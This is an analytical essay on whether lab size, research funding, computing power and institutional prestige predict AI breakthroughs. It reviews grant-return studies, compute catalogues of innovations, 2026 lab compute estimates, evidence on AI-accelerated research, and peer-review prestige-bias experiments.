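Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, judging by figures from its stock-market filing in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The company had revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and $6.6 million per employee over the latest twelve months. Dividing $33 billion by $6.6 million gives 5,000 employees, but the true number must be somewhat higher because the twelve months include an extra quarter of revenue.

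Staff numbers for other labs are less certain. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic each had far fewer staff than Google DeepMind. Staff numbers are reported less often than revenue, so Epoch AI has had to assume that recent growth continued. According to *Trends in economic inputs to AI*, market-research firms often give higher numbers than the media reports Epoch AI uses.

### Do small teams invent and large organisations scale up?

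A popular explanation of these patterns is that small teams invent new methods and large organisations then show what the methods can do at scale. Eight people introduced the Transformer, for example, and much larger teams later used it to build GPT-3, PaLM and Gemini. Adam also fits, with two authors and thousands of later users. But the Transformer team worked at Google and used its computers, so the case supports small teams more than small organisations. The same is true of BERT and of residual connections, which four Microsoft researchers published in 2015 and which are widely used to train very deep networks.

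AlexNet is a partial exception because three people adapted the method and showed that it worked at what was then a large scale. Most of its basic ideas were older, but the team combined them and wrote fast code for two graphics cards.

GPT-3 is a more serious exception. Its 31 authors used a familiar design but found that a large enough model could perform many new tasks after seeing a few examples in its instructions, which no small model could have demonstrated so clearly. The discovery came from scaling up, so it makes little sense to credit a small team with the invention and a large one with the proof.

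Some methods also first appear in large-team reports. DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs to generate text, in its 2024 report on its V2 model, a paper with more than 100 authors. But the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in an interview that the idea had started with one young researcher and that a team then spent months getting it to work. Readers could not have learned this from the author list, and other large labs may have similar cases that they never make public.

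Famous examples are also a poor test of the effect of team size because most papers have few authors. Suppose teams of fewer than 20 write 950 papers a year and larger teams write 50. If eight of the smaller teams' papers and two of the larger teams' papers introduce a successful method, smaller teams produce most of the successes, but each large-team paper is almost five times as likely to be one (4% against 0.8%).

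The order reverses again when success is measured per author. If small teams average five authors and large ones 100, the small teams produce about four times as many successful methods per author. All of these calculations are valid, but a forecaster choosing which papers to read would want the rate per paper, while a funder deciding how many people to put on each project would care more about the rate per person.

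A proper test would start with a list of widely adopted methods and find the first paper on each, then compare the teams behind those papers with the teams behind similar papers from the same year that had little influence. It would record organisation size separately from team size. Until someone does this, the explanation reasonably describes many cases but is too weak to justify ignoring large teams when looking for new methods.

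### Size as a result of success

Reverse causation is a problem when estimating the effect of size as well as funding, because successful labs hire more people. OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, well before it had thousands of employees. A study that compared its current staff with its past breakthroughs would attribute the work of a much smaller company to a large one. OpenAI's high rate of citations per author also comes partly from work it published when it was smaller.

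Suppose two labs start with 100 researchers each and have the same chance of a breakthrough every year. One happens to succeed in the first year, raises money and grows to 400 people, while the other stays at 100. At the end of the second year, the larger lab will probably have more breakthroughs in total, although its extra staff did not improve its chances.

The British biology study has a similar problem. Cook and colleagues asked each leader for the group's current size, but counted its papers from the previous five years. Some groups may have been large because their earlier papers had helped them win grants. The estimate of 1.9 papers per added member could therefore overstate how many more papers a group would publish if it hired someone.

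The simplest remedy, as with funding, is to count researchers first and breakthroughs afterwards, say over the following three years. In the example of the two labs, this would compare a lab of 400 people with one of 100 at the start of the second year and correctly find no difference in their chances of a breakthrough. The study should also control for each lab's earlier breakthroughs, because a strong team may both grow faster and keep succeeding.

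Another approach is to compare each lab with itself as it grows, which removes the effect of any advantage that stays constant, such as a good location. But a lab's compute usually grows with its staff, so the study would have to measure compute too. It would also need to allow for progress in the field, which could make every lab more productive in later years.

A lab's growth may come before a published breakthrough without having caused it, because the lab may have seen promising results in private and hired people before publishing them. Counting only breakthroughs published at least a year after the staff count would reduce this error, but it would also miss any quick benefits of hiring.

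The harder problem is the lack of data. Epoch AI's documentation lists only 51 staff records across all companies, and these cover total staff, not researchers. With so few labs and breakthroughs, even careful researchers would struggle to distinguish a large effect of size from none. They could get more cases by studying teams within labs, and team sizes vary more and change more often than lab sizes, but they would need personnel records that the labs do not publish.

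## Estimating the effect of money and computing power

Money is easier to study than staff numbers, at least in academic science, because public agencies record every grant they award. These grants go to individual academics with budgets far smaller than an AI lab's, so the records can show how research output changes with funding, but not how much a lab could produce with a billion dollars. For AI, the better evidence is about computing power.

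### Returns to research grants

Studies of research funding often treat output as proportional to funding raised to a power:

output = *a* × funding^β

The constant *a* reflects how productive a researcher is, and β measures how quickly output rises with money. If β is 1, doubling the money doubles the output. A β below 1 means diminishing returns. If β is 0.5, for example, doubling the money raises output by only 41%, and a researcher needs four times the money to double output.

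Suppose a funder can give $1 million to one researcher or divide it evenly among four who are equally productive. If β is 0.5, each of the four would produce half as much as the single researcher, so together they would produce twice as much. If β is above 1, dividing the money would reduce the total.

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, estimated β for 374 Canadian researchers with grants from the country's main science funder. They compared each researcher's grants for 2002–2006 with papers published in 2003–2006:

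| Measure of output | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Citations to those papers | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations to the best paper | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Number of very highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

One of Fortin and Currie's values of β was 1.14, although they write that none was above 1. The margin of error for that value includes values below 1. Differences in funding explained at most 28% of the variation between researchers, and only 3–9% of the variation in very highly cited papers.

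Their most useful result for forecasting concerns each researcher's best paper. A researcher with twice the average grant could expect their best paper to get 58% more citations than the best paper of a researcher with an average grant. But two researchers with average grants have two chances at an exceptional paper, and results varied so much that the better of their two best papers usually got even more citations. On average, the better-funded researcher's best paper got 14% fewer citations than the better of those two.

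Fortin and Currie also compared researchers with their own earlier records and found no significant relationship between changes in grants and changes in the number of papers. Past output predicted later output much better than the change in funding did.

Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, used a much larger sample of 12,720 researchers in Quebec. Their estimates of β ranged from 0.08 to 0.32, depending on the field and the measure. These are probably too low. A fifth of the researchers had no grants, and because zero has no logarithm, the estimates depend on which small number replaces zero. When Mongeon and colleagues removed outliers, the range became 0.27 to 1.22. The highest value was for top-cited papers in natural sciences and engineering, and would mean increasing returns. But a more flexible curve fitted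 to data from the same field showed output falling once a researcher received more than about C$300,000 a year.

The best-funded researchers provide a simpler comparison. The top 20 in health had 27 times as much money as other researchers in their field and published six times as many papers. In natural sciences and engineering, the top 20 had 40 times the money and published five times as many papers, with slightly fewer citations per paper than average. These ratios imply a β of about 0.54 in health and 0.44 in natural sciences and engineering. Many of the 20 in natural sciences and engineering were deans or heads of department, who may have put their names on funding applications while colleagues did the research. Mongeon and colleagues therefore do not claim that the money caused the results.

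Most other research supports the same conclusion. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 19 studies of grant size and scientific performance. In 17 of them, larger grants had no benefit, were associated with worse performance, or had returns that levelled off or shrank above some threshold. The threshold varied from a few hundred thousand dollars to about $4.5 million. The other two studies found a benefit but did not look for a threshold.

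### The case for concentrating money

The usual arguments for large grants are that they let a group hire enough people with different skills, plan for longer and buy expensive equipment. Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, give telescopes, particle accelerators and supercomputers as examples of equipment that would often be impossible without concentrated funding. The equipment argument applies well to AI. If an experiment needs 10,000 chips at once, ten groups with 1,000 chips each can't run it.

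Researchers also differ in ability, and diminishing returns do not mean that everyone should receive the same amount. A funder gets the most from a budget when the last dollar adds equally to everyone's output. Under the formula above, this happens when each person's share is proportional to

*a*^(1/(1 − β)).

If β is 0.5, a researcher who is twice as productive as a colleague should receive four times as much money. Dividing the budget 80:20 between them produces about 5% more output than dividing it equally. The closer β is to 1, the more the best allocation favours the most productive researchers.

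It is difficult to identify the researchers who would use extra funding best. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) surveyed professors at about 150 US institutions and asked how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties, on the assumption that people who expect to use money well will sacrifice more to get it. By this measure, a researcher at the 90th percentile of a major field was about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th percentile, and about 29 times as productive in comparisons within narrower fields. The paper calculates that a better allocation of existing resources could raise total output by about 160%.

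They describe their results as plausible upper bounds. Their method uses answers to hypothetical questions to measure what researchers believe about themselves, and some of the most confident researchers may be wrong. It also can't separate talent from the advantages of earlier success. But if the differences are even half as large as estimated, choosing the right people matters more than how much each of them receives.

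### What past AI innovations cost in compute

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 innovations that went into training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations in the original paper's experiments. He also recorded the speed of the hardware, because some methods need many chips at once but only for a short time.

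| Innovation | Year | Sector | Operations (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2017 | Academic | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.3 |
| Transformer | 2017 | Industry | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 |
| PTD-P (splits training across many chips) | 2021 | Industry | Negligible | About 480 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | Industry | 1.1 × 10²³ | Unknown |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Academic | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
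| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | Industry | 3.9 × 10²³ | Unknown |

Some of the most important methods took very little computing power to develop. The Transformer's inventors used one machine with eight chips that are now long out of date. A single H100 chip running at 40% of its rated speed could repeat all their published experiments in a little over a day. Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several words ahead, took almost 10,000 times as many operations as the Transformer experiments.

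Barnett classifies 29 of the innovations as industry work and seven as academic. The experiments behind academic innovations tended to use less compute. Excluding the nine innovations whose experiments used negligible compute, the median was about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP for academic work and 10²² for industry, a 26-fold difference. This comparison includes only six academic cases, so the exact ratio is unreliable. One of the six, a 2024 method of ending training with high-quality data, used more compute than most industry innovations.

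Barnett examined whether governments could slow AI progress by limiting access to compute. He found that about half of the innovations needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. About half could have been developed on eight H100 chips, which many university departments could afford. He concluded that such limits alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

These results make the prospects of small groups today look slightly better than they are. The innovations that used little computing power are mostly old, and seven of the eight from 2024 used more than 6 × 10²² FLOP, far above GPT-2's total. The hardware result also leaves out 13 of the 36 entries, which have no hardware figure. They include nine of the 11 innovations that used the most FLOP, and some of those probably needed far more than eight chips.

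Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the number of operations used grew 2.53-fold a year and the hardware used grew 2.14-fold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so labs with rapidly growing budgets have been able to keep up. A university with a constant budget gains only from cheaper computing, which Barnett puts at 1.3-fold a year. Each year it could pay for only about half as many experiments of the typical size as the year before.

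The growth may have happened partly because researchers with more chips tend to run bigger experiments. Some could have tested the same idea with smaller ones so, as Barnett points out, his figures don't show the minimum compute an innovation needs.

Reported costs also understate the full cost of finding an innovation, because papers seldom report failed experiments. If a lab tests 50 ideas of similar cost for each one that works, its cost per innovation is 50 times what the paper reports. Money can therefore help by paying for more attempts, even when each successful one looks cheap. Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research instead of final training runs, so the unreported cost could be very large.

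The catalogue covers only pre-training, the main phase of training, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models. It also leaves out closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers tend to cite their own work, and DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations listed for its V3 model.

### Methods that work better at scale

The catalogue counts the Transformer as one innovation, the same as a minor improvement. Gundlach and colleagues instead estimated how much compute each change saved and found that most of the savings came from two changes that work better with more compute.

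The larger of the two changes was the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer. The other was a correction to the rules for dividing compute between model size and training data. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published rules in 2020 that they had based partly on models that were too small. In 2022, a second team published the Chinchilla rules, under which developers increase model size and training data in equal proportion.

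At the compute levels of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rules by 3.7 and all the other changes together by about 2.6. Multiplying these gives a total of about 3,360. Since the gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by logarithms:

ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) ≈ 0.88.

The two changes therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be as low as 20, so a small developer benefited far less than a large one from the same published ideas.

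The figure of 352 is an extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), thousands of times fewer than a leading model of 2023. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the performance target became harder. A small error in the estimate of how fast the LSTM improves with scale could change the extrapolated figure a lot, and few researchers have looked for the best way to scale up an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap in growth rates by 25% either way, and the two changes still accounted for most of the total. The calculation leaves out better training data, which may have been an important source of progress.

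*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar distinction between compute-independent advances, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which give most of their benefit only with more compute. It classes the Transformer as compute-dependent, along with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. The compute-independent advances include rotary position embeddings, which encode the order of the words, and layer normalisation.

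They tested the idea by training language models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. The table gives the compute-equivalent gain of each method, so a figure below 1 means that the method wasted compute:

| Method | Type | 50 million | 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
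| Rotary position embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |

Sparse attention, in which a model uses only some of the earlier words, nearly doubled the compute needed for the smaller model but did little harm to the larger one. A team that could only afford the smaller model would probably have abandoned the method.

The experiment supports the distinction less clearly than Sanderson and colleagues suggest. The gains from the supposedly independent methods fell as the model grew. The gain from combining both with FlashAttention fell from 3.5 in the smaller model to 1.8 in the larger one. Neither of the dependent methods reached a gain above 1, though their figures for the larger model may be too low. Both outperformed the unmodified model after the same number of training steps, which should mean a gain of at least 1 under the paper's definition. Two sizes of small model are also too few to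 establish how a method behaves in a very large one.

### Cheap to find, valuable at scale

Barnett's results, which seem to favour small groups, are compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues, which seem to favour rich labs, because Barnett measures the computing power needed to find an idea and Gundlach and colleagues measure its value once developers use it. The Transformer took less computing power to develop than most innovations in Barnett's catalogue, and it provides the largest gain in the study by Gundlach and colleagues. Eight chips were enough to invent it, but its full value appeared only when companies trained models with thousands.

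The experiments behind the Chinchilla rules used about 2,600 times as much compute as those in the Transformer paper. The discovery depended partly on this scale, since small models had helped to mislead an earlier team. Of the two largest known gains, a small group could therefore have produced the Transformer but probably not the Chinchilla rules.

The Transformer was also easy to recognise because it already beat its rivals at the scale where its inventors tested it. A poorly funded group would find it much harder to discover a method that looks useless in small tests, and catalogues of successful ideas can't show how many such methods people have missed. Gundlach and colleagues also raise this possibility. Sanderson and colleagues are more hopeful, saying that researchers may often first identify compute-dependent ideas in small experiments.

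A rich lab therefore has three advantages even if its ideas are no better than anyone else's. It can test more ideas, and it can check them at the scale where some begin to work, both of which make it more likely to produce a breakthrough. It also gains more from the ideas it adopts, which makes it more likely to own the best model but no more likely to produce a breakthrough.

A forecast of which organisations will make an advance therefore depends on the type of advance. A small group has a reasonable chance of inventing a new optimiser or a faster way to run an existing calculation, because it can test these cheaply, but much less chance of discovering a rule about how very large models behave.

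### Spending and results in 2026

If compute were decisive, the labs with the most of it should have the best models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, early enough to have influenced the models they released in 2026:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
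| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These totals include the chips that serve customers. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly equally between serving customers and research, so its research total was closer to 0.9 million. The estimates also use each chip's rated speed, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains, and labs may differ in how well they use their chips.

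Meta is the clearest case of a rich lab that trails. By the central estimates, it had about 84% as much compute as Anthropic. But in November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Meta's Muse Wonder a score of 44 on its Intelligence Index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That score does not cover Meta's stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. Meta's compute is also very uncertain, because outsiders don't know how much of the parent company's supply goes to its AI lab. At the low end of the range, Meta would have had about half as much as Anthropic.

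xAI is a weaker example, although Elon Musk has spent heavily on its data centres. Musk said in November 2026 that its forthcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to International Business Times UK. But the company had the least compute of the five, so a simple ranking by compute would have predicted that it would trail. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has since begun renting some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Owning chips is therefore a poor measure of what a lab can use for research.

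Anthropic reached the frontier on less money than OpenAI. In December 2025 it projected a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion for the year, according to figures Epoch AI took from The Information. That implies total spending of about $9.7 billion. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, which implies that it spent around $17 billion on compute alone in 2025. Anthropic is now catching up in spending. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

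Chinese labs have come close to the leading developers with much less revenue from AI. The best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. China's six leading AI firms together earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Revenue is an imperfect guide to research spending, however, because some Chinese labs belong to large companies that can fund research with profits from their other businesses.

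Part of the reason is that followers need less compute than leaders. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. A lab that arrives six and a half months late would then need a little over half as much compute as the leader did. That saving would not make up for a tenfold difference in research budgets, if the difference is really that large. The followers must also have used their chips more efficiently, or saved money by learning from methods and models that others had already released. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about a tenth as many chip-hours to train as the largest Llama 3.1 model, but this figure excludes the experiments before the final run.

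There are only five frontier developers, and the figures for each are uncertain, so nobody can estimate β for AI labs as Mongeon and colleagues did for academics. A lab seems to need a very large amount of compute to compete for the best model, but among labs with enough, differences of up to about a factor of two don't seem to reliably predict how their models rank. These comparisons also concern the quality of models, not who invented the methods.

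### Turning compute into research labour

In most sciences, more money eventually stops helping because the number of good researchers and the hours they can work are limited. AI agents could change this for AI research, because a lab can use chips to run more agents as well as more experiments.

The effect on returns could be large. Suppose research output depends on both compute and labour:

output = *a* × compute^0.4 × labour^0.4

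Doubling compute with the same staff raises output by 32%. If the extra compute also doubles useful research labour, output rises by 74%. These figures use invented exponents, and in practice agents and experiments would compete for the same chips. But the example shows why past estimates of β could become too low for labs with capable agents.

The best evidence that this has started comes from METR, which evaluates AI models and had access to some of Anthropic's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. Growth in compute could explain the speed-up instead only if that growth had itself accelerated, because compute was already growing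 quickly in the earlier period.

Readers can't fully check METR's conclusion because the public version leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help other developers move faster. The estimate also concerns tasks with clear goals, which are the easiest to train and test AI models on. Progress may be slower on research that requires choosing a good question.

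Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of how much AI has contributed to its recent progress. In October 2026, it reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to guide or contribute to them. According to Decrypt, the company attributed an unusually high score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and investment in the organisation. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the lab, told The News International in an interview published on November 29 that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

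The October account deserves more weight because it came with measurements, including an internal index of capability that had risen at a steady rate. Both accounts could still be accurate if the effect grew quickly in the following weeks, or if AI now does a lot of the work without yet speeding up the whole process. Writing code is only one step in research. If it takes a fifth of a project's time, doing it instantly would shorten the project by only 20%.

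Choosing which experiments to run may be more important, since a good choice saves compute directly. In *TasteVal* (2026), Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks, comparing AI models with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so the comparison depended on who designed better experiments and drew better conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best expert attempts, and efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

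If the same advantage held inside a lab, 100,000 chips would produce as much knowledge as 230,000 under expert direction. The advantage is unlikely to hold for all research. Eight tasks are a small sample, and Jaffe and Sherburn could only use tasks whose outcomes they could score, which excludes many of the questions that lead to a new kind of method.

It is also unclear who would benefit most. Anthropic sells access to Opus 5.5, so a small group can now pay for research skills that it could never have hired, and better choices help most when chips are scarce. But the leading labs can use their strongest models before anyone else and run far more copies of them. If agents keep improving this quickly, a few months of private access could matter more than a large difference in the number of chips.

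## Separating reputation from research quality

A lab's reputation is harder to study than the size of its staff or the number of chips it has, because the people who judge research often know who did it. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that eminent scientists get too much credit for their work, while unknown scientists get too little for equally good work. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that promises more to those who already have plenty. Researchers also use the term for careers in which early success brings money and attention, which then make further success more likely.

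If a famous group's papers get twice as many citations as another group's, the papers may be better, or people may cite them more because the group is famous. Comparing citation counts can't show which explanation is right. The most useful studies compare people who were almost equally good before one of them gained recognition, or show reviewers the same paper with different names on it.

### Just above and below a funding line

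Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied recent PhDs who applied for a Dutch early-career grant worth €250,000. The funder ranked applicants by their review scores and gave grants to everyone above a line. Applicants just above and just below the line had nearly identical scores, so a large difference in their later careers probably came from winning or losing. Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners with the two highest-ranked losers:

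| Later outcome | Narrow losers | Narrow winners |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Held a full professorship 10–16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much grant money as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000, not counting the first grant. But there was no jump in publications, citations or h-indexes at the funding line, so later reviewers were not simply rewarding better research paid for by the first grant.

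Part of the gap arose because losers applied less often. Among those who applied for a mid-career grant, about 25% of losers and 44% of winners succeeded. If losers had applied as often as winners and kept their 25% success rate, about 15% of all losers would have won, so lower participation explains roughly five of the 16 percentage points. This assumes that the extra applicants would have been as strong as the losers who applied. *Early-career setback and future career impact* points out that an early failure may drive out less determined researchers, so the extra applicants might have been weaker.

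The remaining gap fits the Matthew effect, but reputation may not be the whole cause. The first grant also gave winners time and money, which could have helped them write better proposals. A British study, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, found a similar pattern. Winners later raised more research income than losers, but there was no other overall difference in academic output. However, women who won gained more citations than women who lost.

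These results mean that a list of past grants is weak evidence that one researcher is better than a close rival. Early funding may be similarly weak evidence that one AI start-up is better than another, but investors don't publish the rankings needed for a similar test.

### The same paper with and without a famous name

In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly split the reviewers for a conference on web search and data mining into two groups and showed only one group the authors' names and employers. Nearly all of the 500 papers received two reviews from each group. The researchers used the reviews from the group that saw no names as a measure of quality, then estimated how much a well-known name raised the odds of a positive review.

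| Author or employer | Odds multiplied by | Equivalent rise in paper quality | A 30% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous author | 1.63 | 0.61 standard deviations | 41% |
| Top-50 university | 1.58 | 0.57 standard deviations | 40% |
| Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook | 2.10 | 0.92 standard deviations | 47% |

A famous author here is someone with at least 100 papers, including three or more at earlier meetings of the same conference. The last column converts the odds into a probability. For example, a 30% chance means odds of 3 to 7, and multiplying those odds by 2.10 gives 6.3 to 7, or 47%.

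These estimates may be too high. The two reviewers who judged a paper without seeing names often disagreed, with a correlation of only 0.38, so their average score was a rough measure of quality. If famous authors did write better papers, this score would capture only part of the difference, and the analysis would attribute the rest to their names. Reviewers also chose which papers they wanted to read, and those who could see names favoured papers from top universities and companies. *The role of author identities in peer review* notes that other researchers have published concerns about the experiment's design and methods. However, the papers themselves carried no names for either group of reviewers, which could have made the effect look smaller than it would normally be.

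Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, avoided the problem of measuring quality by using a single manuscript. Its real authors were Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same university and took part in the study. A finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and each reviewer saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. The cleanest comparison uses 313 reports from people who had agreed to review before seeing any name:

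| Name on the paper | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 23% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 65% | 10% |

Nobody had posted the paper online or presented it, so reviewers could not look up the authors. The result is strong evidence that a name alone can change how experts judge a paper. But the study used only one paper, and few real comparisons are as extreme as one between a Nobel laureate and a near-unknown. The penalty for obscurity is also less certain than the bonus for fame. When the invitation to review named Inoua, the reviewers who accepted judged the paper more leniently, and his disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant.

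An older and better-known experiment is harder to interpret. Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted 12 published papers to the journals that had printed them, using invented authors and institutions. Editors and reviewers recognised three, and the journals rejected eight of the other nine. But no papers were resubmitted under their original names for comparison, so some of those rejections could have come from ordinary disagreement between reviewers. When a leading AI conference tested two parallel committees, the results suggested that a second committee would have accepted only 38–64% of the papers the first one chose.

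### Reputation at AI conferences

Most large AI conferences now hide authors' names from reviewers, but reviewers can still sometimes work out who wrote a paper. *Prestige over merit* (2025) notes that they often recognise senior authors. Tomkins and colleagues cite software that could identify the author of an anonymous paper 40–50% of the time, and 80% of the time for authors with at least 100 earlier papers. Many authors also post a preprint under their names before the reviews begin.

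Two studies from 2026 used those preprints to look for reputation bias at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, compared submissions that had an early preprint with submissions that did not. They assumed that a paper's expected rating is

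q(r) + γ × r if reviewers can see the authors, and

q(r) + γ × r̄ if they cannot.

Here *r* is the authors' reputation, q(*r*) is the average quality of papers by authors with that reputation, and r̄ is the average reputation of all authors. When reviewers can't see names, ratings can rise with reputation only because the papers are better. If reviewers also reward the name, ratings rise faster with reputation when names are visible, and γ is the difference between the two slopes.

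Zhao and colleagues sorted universities and companies into ten tiers of prestige. On a scale from 0 to 10, each step up in the authors' average tier was associated with a rating 0.050 points higher for papers without an early preprint and 0.071 points higher for papers with one. The difference of 0.021 points per tier adds up to only 0.19 points between the bottom and top tiers. The link between prestige and ratings was therefore about 70% as strong for papers without an early preprint as for papers with one.

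That suggests prestigious institutions got higher ratings mostly because of the papers themselves. This conclusion assumes the two sets of papers were otherwise similar, but authors who posted preprints came from more prestigious institutions on average. Reviewers may also have recognised some of the anonymous authors, which would make γ too small. The difference between the slopes was not statistically significant when Zhao and colleagues used only the first author's institution.

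*Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) examined a later stage, when senior organisers called area chairs decide on papers with middling scores. Among 10,416 such papers from 2019–2025, those without an author from a top-25 computer science institution were 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less likely to be accepted than others with the same scores. A stricter test could not rule out chance, but among 5,486 papers from 2026 the gap was 2.8 points and passed that test. In the earlier years, the gap was 3.4 points for papers with a preprint and 0.2 points for the rest, as one would expect if names seen on preprints influenced the chairs.

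Ibrahim and colleagues also found that accepted papers from less prestigious institutions later received slightly fewer citations than the others, even after adjusting for how widely cited their authors already were. If chairs had held papers from these institutions to a higher standard, the accepted ones should have been better and therefore cited more. The chairs may have treated prestige as a clue to quality and been roughly right. But prestige also attracts citations, and the adjustment may not have removed all of that advantage.

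Both studies found much smaller effects than Huber and colleagues did, probably because ICLR hides names and the institutions differ less in prestige than a Nobel laureate and a novice do. However, ICLR's earlier switch to hidden names reduced prestige bias less than hoped, and reviewers disagreed more afterwards, according to Information Matters' *does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022). *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* adds that controlled experiments are rare, usually cover one journal or conference, and sometimes reach incompatible conclusions. ICLR scores given without visible names are still a better guide to an AI paper's quality than opinions formed after its authors are known.

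A forecaster who asks an AI model to rate papers should also remove the authors' names. Zhao and colleagues gave five models the same 600 submissions with different descriptions of the author. Four of the models rated submissions 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the author was described as a famous researcher rather than a little-known one. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the paper reports averages of both 0.32 and 0.18 points for what appears to be the same set-up. Even without names, a model may recognise a well-known paper from its training data.

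### What a prestigious workplace adds

A famous institution can also make its researchers more productive. In *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019) separated the effect of where computer scientists work from that of where they trained, using records for 2,453 faculty members at all 205 PhD-granting computer science departments in the United States and Canada.

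They first paired people who took jobs at departments of different prestige but had trained at similarly prestigious departments and had similar records before they were hired. In the first five years of the job, the person at the more prestigious department published 5.1 more papers on average and received 344 more citations. The median difference in citations was only 112, so a few very successful people raised the average. They then paired people who worked at similarly prestigious departments but had trained at departments of different prestige. Those with more prestigious training received 301 more citations but did not publish more papers.

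Way and colleagues tested whether top departments are more productive because they hire more productive people. New faculty at a department ten places higher in the ranking had published only 0.28 more papers in the five years before they were hired, too few to explain the later gap. Top departments were also no more likely to push out less productive staff. But a hiring committee may notice promise that a publication list doesn't show, for example in a letter of recommendation, so selection could still explain part of the difference.

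The result is also less useful for predicting an individual's output than the averages suggest. The person at the more prestigious department published more in only 57% of the pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance.

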